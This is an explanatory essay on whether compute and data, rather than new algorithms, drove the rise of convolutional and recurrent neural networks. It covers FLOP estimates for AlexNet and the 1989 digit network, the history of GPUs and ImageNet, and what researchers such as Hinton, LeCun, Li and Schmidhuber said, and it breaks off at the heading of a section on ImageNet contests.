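# Did compute and data, rather than new algorithms, drive the rise of convolutional and recurrent neural networks?

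## What is claimed, and what compute, data and algorithms mean

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and recurrent neural networks (RNNs) are two families of machine-learning model, used mainly on images and on sequences such as speech and text, respectively. Kunihiko Fukushima proposed an early convolutional design in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs had trained a CNN to recognise handwritten digits. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), the most successful recurrent design, in 1997. Through the 1990s and 2000s, however, other methods mostly did as well or better, and few people in computer vision expected neural networks to overtake them. In 2012 a CNN named AlexNet won the field's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years CNNs dominated vision, and LSTMs had become the standard tool in speech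 recognition and machine translation.

The usual explanation for the delay is that the ideas were sound all along but lacked fast enough computers and large enough datasets. Versions of this explanation predate AlexNet. Six years before it, in a talk titled *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, LeCun (2006) asked why computer vision and the study of biological vision were growing together again. He answered "Machine Learning" and "Moore's Law", the long trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. People have argued ever since about how to weigh ideas, such as machine learning, against resources, such as computing power.

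### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Without the non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a score for each possible label.

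Training means finding good weights. It starts from random ones. For each training example the computer runs the network forward and compares the output with the correct answer by means of a loss, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, applying the chain rule of calculus, and yields the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

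new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The two halves of this cycle are called the forward pass and the backward pass. The computer usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples before it changes the weights. One trip through the whole training set is an epoch, and training commonly takes tens of epochs.

A network with many weights can reach a low loss on its training examples by fitting their chance features, and then fail on new examples. This is called overfitting, and it is why researchers report errors on test examples that were not used in training. Both more data and techniques that limit how freely the weights can fit the training examples reduce overfitting. Such a technique can therefore sometimes substitute for more data.

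### Convolution and recurrence

In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer instead applies small filters, for example 5 by 5 pixels with 25 weights, at every position of the image, and each filter keeps the same weights throughout. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. One filter can serve the whole image because an edge or a corner looks much the same wherever it occurs.

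A network with shared weights can have few weights and still need a lot of arithmetic. According to the survey *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016), AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold 2.3 million weights and need 666 million multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) per image, so each weight is used about 290 times on average. Its three fully connected layers hold 58.6 million weights and need 58.6 million multiply-adds. The convolutional layers therefore account for about 4 percent of the weights and 92 percent of the arithmetic.

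Sharing weights is itself an algorithmic idea, and its inventors defended it as a way to manage with little data. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), a companion to the paper on the Bell Labs digit network, gives as its basic design principle using as few free parameters as possible without weakening the network too much. It argues that good generalisation requires a design with "a certain amount of a priori knowledge about the problem".

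A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the new input (a word, or a slice of sound) with its state, a list of numbers left over from the previous step, to produce the next state. It uses the same weights at every step, much as a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position of an image. This causes two difficulties. First, during training the gradient must pass back through all the steps, and if each one multiplies it by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it remains after a hundred. The LSTM was designed to address this with gates that let information and gradients survive over many steps. Second, step 50 cannot begin before step 49 has finished, so a processor that can do thousands of operations at once has fewer to run in parallel. A convolution can process all positions of an image at the same time.

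### Three versions of the claim

"Compute and data did it" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

- The waiting claim: researchers had the main ideas before 2010, and the ideas waited for resources.
- The scale claim: most of the improvement since 2012 came from more compute and more data.
- The no-new-ideas claim: ideas newer than the original designs hardly mattered.

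The waiting claim concerns how the rise began, so it could be true even if every later gain came from new inventions. Its weak point is the word "main". Convolution, backpropagation and the LSTM predate 2010, but AlexNet also contained newer parts, so defending the claim requires showing that the old parts would have been enough without them. The scale claim is about amounts, so testing it requires a unit for comparing compute, data and ideas, which is hard to find. The no-new-ideas claim is much stronger. If compute and data supplied 60 percent of the progress, the scale claim would be true but the no-new-ideas claim would be false.

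The best-known argument on this question is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher. Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The underlying reason he gives is the continued exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. He argues that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a system helps in the short term and satisfies them personally, but later plateaus and even holds back progress, and that the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up computation through search or learning.

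Sutton gives four cases. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation won a 1970s competition against methods built on human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning was a further step in the same direction. In vision, researchers first searched for edges, generalised cylinders or hand-designed features, and he wrote that all of this has since been discarded.

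Of the three versions, Sutton's essay supports the scale claim, but only qualitatively and over the long run, with no measurements or shares of credit. It puts nearly all the weight on compute and mentions data only once, as the "huge training sets" of speech recognition. It doesn't directly support the waiting claim, since Sutton doesn't argue that the winning methods were already there and complete. The essay as a whole is about which ideas pay off, although one sentence, that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation", sounds like the no-new-ideas claim on its own. The statistical speech models of the 1970s were new methods that also needed a lot of computation, and Sutton says they succeeded because massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use".

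Convolution fits poorly with Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson". He acknowledges that modern vision networks still use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are the prior knowledge that the Bell Labs group built in. His four cases are also all ones in which the pattern he describes held. The essay cannot show how often the pattern failed, or how much of any one success was due to compute.

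### Counting compute

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or one multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. A multiply-add counts as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one because the hardware carries it out as a single instruction. This difference alone produces many disagreements by a factor of two.

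Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has the standard formula:

training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × epochs × training examples

The factor of 3 covers one forward and one backward pass. For each layer, the backward pass computes both the gradient for that layer's weights and the error signal for the layer below. Each takes about as much compute as the forward pass through that layer, so the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Epoch AI listed the exceptions in a separate analysis of the backward-to-forward ratio. The first layer has no layer below it, so it needs no error signal. In networks without compute-heavy convolutions, very small batches make the weight update a noticeable share of the compute, and the backward pass can then take three times as much as the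 forward pass. For a typical CNN, the factor of 3 is close enough. If nobody has published the FLOP per forward pass, twice the number of connections is a good estimate, counting a shared weight once for every place it is used.

AlexNet makes a good first case, because its authors reported what the formula needs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), trained it for 90 epochs on about 1.2 million images. A forward pass takes about 1.43 × 10⁹ FLOP. So:

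3 × 1.43 × 10⁹ × 90 × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Two checks count against another published figure for AlexNet, 4 × 10⁹ FLOP per forward pass. First, the layer-by-layer table in *Hardware for Machine Learning* adds up to 724 million multiply-adds, or 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP. Second, the higher figure would require an implausibly large share of the hardware's capacity. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At full speed for 5.5 days, the pair could have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. OpenAI assumed a third of peak speed, which gives 5 × 10¹⁷. A forward pass of 4 × 10⁹ FLOP would imply a training total of 1.3 × 10¹⁸, or 86 percent of the theoretical maximum, and Epoch AI considers anything above 75 percent very unlikely even on a single GPU.

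OpenAI's own direct count for AlexNet was 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its printed inputs, which include a rounded 0.75 billion multiply-adds per pass, multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷, a negligible difference. Later work has kept the lower number. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images as its baseline for AlexNet.

This textbook figure covers training one network once. The contest entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of 15 million images, so the winning score took several times as much compute. Krizhevsky also spent months of 2012 tuning the design, which took more compute still. Epoch AI advises analysts to count pre-training but leave out tuning runs, mostly because hardly anyone reports them.

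Now the older network. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a small CNN on 7,291 images of digits from envelopes. The network has about 64,000 connections, so a forward pass takes 64,000 multiply-adds, or 128,000 FLOP. Training took 23 epochs, which makes 23 × 7,291 = 167,693 presentations of an image:

3 × 128,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

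The group updated the weights after every image, so a strict count would include those updates. With fewer than 10,000 distinct weights, they would add only about 5 percent.

| | Digit network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Values per image | 256 (16 × 16, grey) | 150,528 (224 × 224, three colours) | 590 |
| FLOP per forward pass | 128,000 | 1.43 billion | 11,000 |
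| Epochs | 23 | 90 | 4 |
| Distinct weights | 9,760 | about 60 million | 6,000 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7 million |

The factor of 7 million is far above the historical trend. OpenAI found that the compute behind headline results doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012, which would give a factor of about 3,000 over the 23 years from 1989 to 2012. Longer training accounts for a factor of only about two, since the 1989 run took three days and AlexNet took five or six. The rest came from faster hardware. The 2012 machines did around four million times as many useful operations per second as the 1989 workstation, on which training AlexNet would have taken some 60,000 years. This comparison covers only two networks, and OpenAI regards its own pre-2012 estimates as good only to an order of magnitude, but no plausible error would close the gap between 3,000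 and 7 million.

The comparison is also limited because the two networks solved different problems, with one recognizing ten digits and the other a thousand kinds of object. The ratio measures how much more AlexNet used, but it doesn't show how much a given network improves with more compute.

For recurrent networks, the formula also multiplies by the number of steps in the sequence, because the forward pass repeats at each one. An LSTM does about four times the arithmetic of a plain recurrent layer of the same size, since it has four sets of weights. OpenAI estimated the training compute of Deep Speech 2, a recurrent speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. Each step takes 98 million multiply-adds, and one second of audio makes 50 steps, so twenty epochs over 12,000 hours of speech come to 43 billion steps. At six FLOP per multiply-add (two for the operation, times three for the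 passes), the total is about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than 50 times AlexNet. The estimate from GPU time is 2.1 × 10¹⁹. Counts for recurrent networks are somewhat rougher than for CNNs. Epoch AI applies its 1:2 ratio of forward to backward compute only to non-recurrent networks, and its guide multiplies by 3.5 instead of 3 for recurrent ones. OpenAI gives 7.3 × 10¹⁸ for an early recurrent translation system, but its published inputs multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹. That gap is within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for.

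### Data and algorithmic ideas

Data means the examples that a network trains on, measured in images, hours of speech or words. Examples can also differ greatly in size. AlexNet trained on 165 times as many images as the 1989 network, and each image held about 590 times as many values, so its training set held nearly 100,000 times as many values.

An algorithmic idea is any change in architecture, training method or scaling recipe that alters the result at the same compute and data. Some cases are borderline. AlexNet's training program cut random patches out of each picture and mirrored some of them, which multiplied the distinct inputs without adding photographs. This counts as an idea under the definition, though it serves the same purpose as more data. Krizhevsky's fast GPU code counts as compute, however ingenious it was, because it doesn't change the result of a given number of operations.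 Someone who classified these two cases differently would reach a different conclusion about what drove the rise, even while agreeing on the facts.

### Why "what share?" has no single answer

The percentage of progress credited to compute can depend on the order in which the improvements are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method has an error of 40 percent, that extra compute divides the error by four, and that a new idea divides it by two. Together they bring the error down to 5 percent, a fall of 35 points. If the compute comes first, it cuts the error from 40 to 10 and gets 86 percent of the credit. If the idea comes first, compute cuts the error only from 20 to 5 and gets 43 percent. Neither order is more correct. Erdil and Besiroglu met this problem when they tried to divide up progress on ImageNet, and they used Shapley values, which average over all possible orders.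 Averaging is a reasonable way to settle the question, but it is a convention.

Logarithms give a consistent split of the credit only if the effects of compute and ideas multiply. If compute divides the error by four and a new idea halves it, compute gets two thirds of the credit on a logarithmic scale, whatever the order. But this requires the idea to halve the error at every scale, and often it will not. Erdil and Besiroglu draw an analogy with algorithms, where a procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem can be slower than one whose time grows with the square, if the problem is small and the first has a large overhead. With running times of 1,000 × N and N × N, the first is slower for every N below 1,000 and faster for every N above it. If neural networks behave like this, an idea can be worthless in 1995 and decisive in 2015, and its value in 2015 belongs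 to the idea and the compute jointly. OpenAI made a milder version of this point when it described compute as "often complementary to algorithmic advances".

The answer also depends on the target accuracy. With enough extra compute, an old method may reach a modest target, which makes scale look like the whole explanation. If the target is high enough, the old method may never reach it with any amount of compute, and new algorithms then seem to explain nearly everything.

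Data and compute also overlap. At a fixed number of epochs, 165 times as many images require 165 times as much compute, and larger images increase the compute for each pass. The 7-million-fold increase in compute from 1989 to 2012 is the product of 165 for the number of images, about 590 for the size of each image, about 19 for extra arithmetic per input value and about 4 for extra epochs. The first two factors multiply to nearly 100,000 and represent growth in both data and compute, so very little of the difference between the two networks is compute unrelated to data.

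Narrower questions do have answers. One can ask how far the error falls when somebody multiplies the compute by ten and changes nothing else, or how far it rises when somebody removes a single idea. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose another, and measured algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes, as the years go by, to reach a past level of performance. Researchers have gone at such questions in seven ways:

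- The historical record supplies the dates at which the ideas, the processors and the datasets arrived, which the waiting claim depends on.
- Competitions give every entrant the same training data, so that differences between entries come from compute, ideas and skill.
- Some researchers have trained old networks again with newer means, adding modern techniques or more data one at a time.
- Scaling experiments change only the amount of data or only the compute.
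- Ablations take one component out of a working network and measure the loss.
- Statistical estimates fit a formula to many published image classifiers and divide the progress among the factors, in the manner of Erdil and Besiroglu.
- Comparisons of recurrent networks with Transformers, a 2017 design that relates all positions of a sequence in parallel, put the no-new-ideas claim to a test, because both kinds of network had access to the same growth in hardware and text.

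## The historical record: when the ideas, the hardware and the datasets arrived

According to the waiting claim, researchers had the main ideas before 2010 and lacked only resources. If so, the ideas should predate the resources, and nobody should have had to invent anything essential in between. The table compares the dates of the ideas, hardware and datasets.

| Years | Ideas | Hardware | Data |
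|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1980 | Rectified linear units (1969); neocognitron (1979 in Japanese, 1980 in English) | | |
| 1986–1990 | Backpropagation becomes popular (1986); CNNs trained with it for speech (1987) and digits (1989); a forerunner of dropout (1990) | Workstations | 7,291 zip-code digits (1989) |
| 1997–2000 | LSTM (1997); LeCun's seven-layer CNN (1998); forget gate (2000) | Nvidia's first GPU (1999) | MNIST digits (1998) |
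| 2004–2007 | Layer-by-layer pre-training (2006); CTC training (2006) | Neural networks on GPUs (2004); CNNs on GPUs (2006); CUDA (2006) | Caltech 101; work on ImageNet begins (2007) |
| 2009–2012 | Better initialisation and rectified units in deep networks (2010–2011); dropout (2012) | Deep belief networks on GPUs (2009); Swiss GPU CNNs (2011) | ImageNet (2009); its yearly contest (from 2010) |

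Many of the dates for the ideas come from Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022). He co-invented the LSTM and gives his own group a prominent place in the history, which he concedes seems to imply a conflict of interest. The publication dates are easy to check, but his judgements about which steps mattered need more caution.

### The ideas

Fukushima's neocognitron alternated convolutional layers with downsampling layers, which shrink a feature map by merging neighbouring values. CNNs kept that design for decades. The neocognitron did not use backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the method in 1970 and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982, but it became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated it in 1986. According to Schmidhuber, Alex Waibel was the first to combine convolution, shared weights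 and backpropagation, in a 1987 speech network. The Bell Labs digit network followed in 1989.

By the mid-1990s LeCun's networks were reading cheques for American banks. According to Cade Metz's book on the field's history, they at one point read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States. CNNs were therefore already in commercial use, and the delay was in handling larger and more complex images, on which LeCun and others tried neural networks without much success. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of AlexNet in the online newsletter Understanding AI, reports that LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights. It finds few differences between their architectures.

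AlexNet did differ in using rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. How old these are depends on what counts as their beginning. Schmidhuber traces ReLU to a 1969 paper by Fukushima and dropout to Stephen Hanson's "stochastic delta rule" of 1990. On that dating, every important part of AlexNet was in print more than 20 years before AlexNet. Dating them instead by when somebody showed that they help a deep network gives 2010–2011 for ReLU and 2012 for dropout. The later dates seem fairer for testing the claim that the ideas were waiting for hardware and data, since an idea that nobody knew to apply to deep networks wasn't really available. But slow computers may be part of the reason nobody knew, because finding out meant training many deep networks.

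A mistaken belief also slowed progress. Before 2010 many researchers thought that a network with many layers would not train well unless each layer first learned from unlabelled data, a procedure called unsupervised pre-training. Hinton's group had revived it in 2006 with deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time. In 2010 Dan Cireșan, in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, beat the record on the MNIST digits with plain backpropagation on a GPU, without pre-training.

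The prediction fits recurrent networks less well. Hochreiter analysed the vanishing gradient in his 1991 diploma thesis, and the LSTM came out as a technical report in 1995 and as a journal article in 1997. That design lacked the forget gate, which lets the network clear its stored state. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added it in a 2000 paper, and Schmidhuber says everybody now uses their version. Training on speech was also difficult because recordings aren't aligned with their transcripts, so somebody would have to mark which slice of sound belongs to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006, lets the network learn the alignment and the recognition together. LSTMs trained with CTC won three handwriting competitions in 2009, for French, Farsi and Arabic.

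The LSTM's first competition wins came twelve years after it was published in 1997, but only three years after CTC, the 2006 method they used. Anyone who holds that the recurrent idea was complete in 1997 has to explain why those wins used CTC. Industrial success came later still, when Google put CTC-trained LSTMs into speech recognition on Android phones in 2015 and built Google Translate on a pair of LSTMs in 2016. Schmidhuber does give compute a role here. His group had shown in 2001 that an LSTM could learn artificial languages that older statistical models could not, but by his account computing still had to become 1,000 times cheaper before translation was possible.

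Neural networks also made some progress before 2009. The timeline in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) lists contest-winning neural networks in 1994 and more in 2003. But they had no general advantage over their rivals, mainly kernel methods such as the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

### Graphics processors

Schmidhuber estimates that the price of a given amount of computation has fallen tenfold every five years since 1941, which implies a fall of about 40,000-fold from 1989 to 2012. The useful speed of the machine that trained AlexNet was about four million times that of the machine that trained the digit network, a gain a hundred times larger than the price trend implies. The comparison is loose because the machines did not cost the same, but the switch from ordinary processors to GPUs probably explains a good part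 of the gap.

An ordinary processor does its calculations mostly one after another. A GPU contains hundreds of small processing units that work at the same time, which games use to draw different areas of the screen. Neural networks suit GPUs because each layer consists of many multiplications that don't depend on one another. Researchers were running neural networks on GPUs by 2004. The reference list of Schmidhuber's anniversary article *2011* (2021) gives speed-ups of 20 times for small conventional networks (Oh and Jung, 2004), 4 times for shallow CNNs that read documents (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006), and 60 times for the deep CNNs that Cireșan and colleagues trained in 2011. The three teams timed different networks on different machines, so the numbers don't form a trend.

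In late 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford trained deep belief networks on GPUs in 2009. The same year, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a speech recogniser, and the quality of the results surprised Hinton. He later recalled telling a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

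AlexNet's training run took less than a week and would have taken most of a year on a processor 60 times slower. Understanding AI estimates that AlexNet's GPUs gave a speedup of hundreds of times, in which case the run would have taken several years without them. Krizhevsky's months of tuning would not have been feasible at either speed. Fast hardware therefore also helped researchers find out which ideas worked, and the compute count of the final network does not include that contribution.

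Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind for CUDA, not neural networks. Few customers wanted it at first, and downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. The hardware of 2012 was therefore not a product of the success of neural networks. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Prices fall much more slowly than that, so most of the acceleration must have come from larger budgets. Companies increased their budgets after they had seen neural networks work, so the later growth in compute was partly an effect of the networks' rise as well as a cause of it.

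### The making of ImageNet

The digit networks were trained on small datasets. MNIST, which followed the set of 7,291 zip-code digits, had 60,000 training images that LeCun and colleagues assembled from handwriting collected by the US standards institute NIST. Fei-Fei Li made Caltech 101, one of the standard collections of object photographs, during her doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. It had 9,000 images in 101 categories, which she checked herself over a few months. She also noticed that algorithms tended to do better on larger and more varied training sets.

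Li moved to Princeton in January 2007 and decided to build a much larger image dataset. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and she wanted pictures of all of them. She took her list of categories from WordNet, a database that arranges 140,000 English words by meaning. Removing the verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns left about 22,000 countable things.

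ImageNet's pictures came from search engines. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that the team searched for the synonyms of each category, then for the same words combined with the parent category, so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog", and then repeated the searches in other languages. Search results contain many wrong pictures, so people had to check them. Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates for this, but she and her doctoral student Jia Deng worked out that it would take more than 18 years.

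Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website on which anyone can pay strangers small sums for small tasks, cut the time to two years. Workers looked at grids of candidate pictures, and a picture went into the collection only if a convincing majority agreed that it showed the category. The team set the required majority for each category from the answers of a small pool of annotators. Li's budget covered three people for each of 14 million images, or roughly 42 million judgements. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the organisers of the contest built on the collection, reports that the first version of every labelling interface was bad, and usually unusable.

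Few people thought ImageNet was worth the trouble. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. Most of the field was working on models, and colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could make use of so many images. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data", Li said in an interview in September 2024. When her team presented the dataset in 2009, with 3.2 million images ready, the conference gave them a poster rather than a talk.

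To attract attention, Li turned ImageNet into a yearly contest with a smaller set of 1,000 categories. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that when practitioners say "ImageNet", they usually mean the contest's 2012 classification data, about 1.2 million training images, and not the whole collection.

The first two contests seemed to prove the doubters right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with small improvements each time, and Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms. These results are useful evidence because the best established methods made very little progress with a dataset of the size that AlexNet later used.

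The contest's organisers nevertheless concluded that the breakthroughs in recognition could never have happened on a smaller scale, though they had no experiment to support this. They are probably right about recognising a thousand kinds of object, but the Swiss GPU networks of 2011 were winning contests on traffic signs and Chinese characters with much less data.

ImageNet probably could not have been made ten years earlier at an affordable price. It needed a web full of photographs, search engines to find them and a large pool of low-paid workers, and Mechanical Turk was only a couple of years old when Li started. From about 2005 on, though, the project mainly lacked a person willing to do it. The claim that the algorithms were waiting for data tends to overlook this, because it treats data as something that accumulates on its own.

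### What the participants say

The best-known diagnosis is Hinton's. In a set of slides from about January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, he asked what had actually been wrong with backpropagation in 1986, and answered that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions. He gave four real reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
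3. Researchers initialised the weights badly.
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity.

Two of the four items on this list are about resources and two are about algorithms, though people often quote it as support for the resources explanation. Hinton doesn't rank the four or say whether fixing any two would have been enough. His orders of magnitude are reasonable. His factor for compute fits the growth from the digit network to AlexNet, and his factor for data lies between the growth in images and the growth in input values.

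An earlier slide in the same talk makes the list harder to apply to CNNs. Hinton says that by the 1990s people in machine learning had largely given up on backpropagation because it couldn't make good use of several hidden layers and didn't work well in recurrent networks. He makes an exception for time-delay networks (Waibel's design) and convolutional networks. The algorithmic problems on the list therefore seem to have hurt deep fully connected networks and recurrent networks most. CNNs could already learn with several layers in 1989, so the two reasons about scale should matter more for them. This is an inference from two slides, and ReLU and better initialisation may have helped CNNs too.

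Hinton's emphasis has also shifted. In the undated abstract of an older talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he named two obstacles, a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights, and offered pre-training, an algorithm, as the cure for both. By the 2015 slides he considered pre-training unnecessary for finding good weights and useful mainly when labels are scarce. In later slides for a Toronto audience, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he wrote that deep networks work given a lot of data, a lot of compute "and a few technical tricks". In 2022, ten years after AlexNet, he told VentureBeat that the decade's progress was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". He gave scale a little more of the credit each time. He may simply have learned more, or the intervening successes of large networks may have coloured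 his memory.

LeCun told VentureBeat in the same year that he'd had very little doubt that techniques like those of the 1980s and 1990s would eventually win. His 2006 talk, which paired machine learning with Moore's law, shows that he was thinking along these lines before the success. Without it, his recollection would be weak evidence, since people who turn out to be right often remember having been certain. Hinton recalled that in 2007 "it wasn't appropriate to have two papers on deep learning at a conference".

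In the 2024 interview, Li described AlexNet as the first time neural networks, big data and GPU computing came together. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern machine learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* (2025) likewise reported that seven people, including Hinton, LeCun, Li and Huang, shared the award for advances in algorithms, hardware and datasets. The award doesn't show the relative importance of the three.

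In a section of his history titled "It's the Hardware, Stupid!", Schmidhuber argues that the recent breakthroughs of old algorithms would have been impossible without better hardware. Hardly anyone disputes this. In the anniversary article, he makes the stronger claim that ReLU and dropout helped AlexNet but weren't needed to win vision contests, and that around 2011 the only really important task for CNNs was to make known training methods run much faster on GPUs. His evidence is that his group's network used neither and won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012.

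That evidence is real and bears directly on the no-new-ideas claim, but it covers only the contests in question, none of which was the ImageNet classification task. The conclusion also suits its author, because his group had contributed fast GPU training, while AlexNet was known for ReLU and dropout. Hinton's testimony has the opposite slant, since he credits data he didn't collect and chips he didn't design, which somewhat plays down his own inventions. I put more weight on it for that reason, though both men are recalling a history in which they had a stake.

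*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the hardware explanation "obviously an incomplete explanation", because many other innovations went into the vision breakthrough of 2010–2012 and because prominent scientists had argued against neural networks and held back their development. It still counts cheap computation and data as a key condition, since deep learning is one of the few methods that can use so much of both.

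### The dataset-lag argument

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to answer this question by checking how old the key algorithm and the key dataset were at the time of six well-publicised AI advances.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
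| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | CNN | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
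| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithms were about 18 years old when the breakthroughs came, while the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross's arithmetic is correct, and he hypothesized from it that datasets might have been the limiting factor, with the right algorithms already published but unused.

The obvious weakness is the choice of cases. All six are successes, so the sample cannot show how often a new dataset led to no breakthrough, and none involves a recurrent network. Counterexamples are also easy to find. When Cireșan broke the MNIST record in 2010, the dataset was twelve years old and the GPU was the new part. In 2009, Hinton's group beat the best earlier result on TIMIT, a speech dataset from around 1990. Including such cases would lengthen the dataset lag.

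Wissner-Gross also dates algorithms and datasets differently. For each algorithm he gives the year of an ancestor and notes that the system used a "variant" of it, but for each dataset he gives the year of the version actually used. He dates GoogLeNet's algorithm to the CNN of 1989. Had he dated it to AlexNet, whose approach GoogLeNet extended, the algorithm would have been two years old, newer than the four-year-old ImageNet. This change alone lowers the average age of the algorithms only to 14.3 years, so the gap he reports remains. But the same objection applies to the Atari player, which combined Q-learning with a deep CNN, and dating datasets by their ancestors would make ImageNet a variant of Caltech 101.

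A short lag between a dataset and a breakthrough is also partly to be expected, because nobody can reach human-level accuracy on ImageNet before ImageNet exists, and researchers prefer to announce results on recent benchmarks. In the Atari case, the "dataset" is a set of games used for both training and testing. Deep Blue is a doubtful example for another reason, since Sutton and most others credit its win to massive search, which depends on compute.

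The comparison omits hardware and would be much less convincing if it were included. Researchers nearly always use recent machines, so the hardware lag would be as short as the dataset lag, and by the same reasoning chips would be the limiting factor.

### What the dates can settle

Backpropagation-trained CNNs existed for 23 years before AlexNet without taking over computer vision, so the algorithm was not sufficient by itself. The dates are equally strong evidence that neither GPUs nor data was sufficient alone. Neural networks ran on GPUs in 2004 and CNNs did in 2006, but vision research carried on as before. ImageNet's contest data was available in 2010, but support vector machines gained little from it.

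The missing factor is harder to identify because so much arrived together. When AlexNet won in the autumn of 2012, the contest data was two years old, the fast GPU code for deep CNNs was one year old, the work on initialisation and ReLU in deep networks was one or two years old, and dropout was new. From this one success, we cannot tell whether one of these four ingredients was decisive or all were necessary. The Swiss wins of 2011 help a little, because they came without ImageNet, ReLU or dropout, but they were on smaller problems.

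Some of the delay may have come from researchers not trying neural networks, rather than from a lack of ideas, hardware or data. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's team was the first to submit a deep neural network to the ImageNet contest, in its third year. CUDA had been available since 2006 and the data since 2010, and the other teams had access to both. Li later wrote that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact encased in glass". The date of the first success therefore doesn't show how much earlier the same combination of ideas, hardware and data would have worked if somebody had tried it.

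## Competitions and benchmarks with the same training data for everyone

Contests can help answer questions that the dates alone cannot. If every entrant trains on the same images, the number of images cannot explain why one entry beat another.

### The ImageNet challenge from 2010 to 2015

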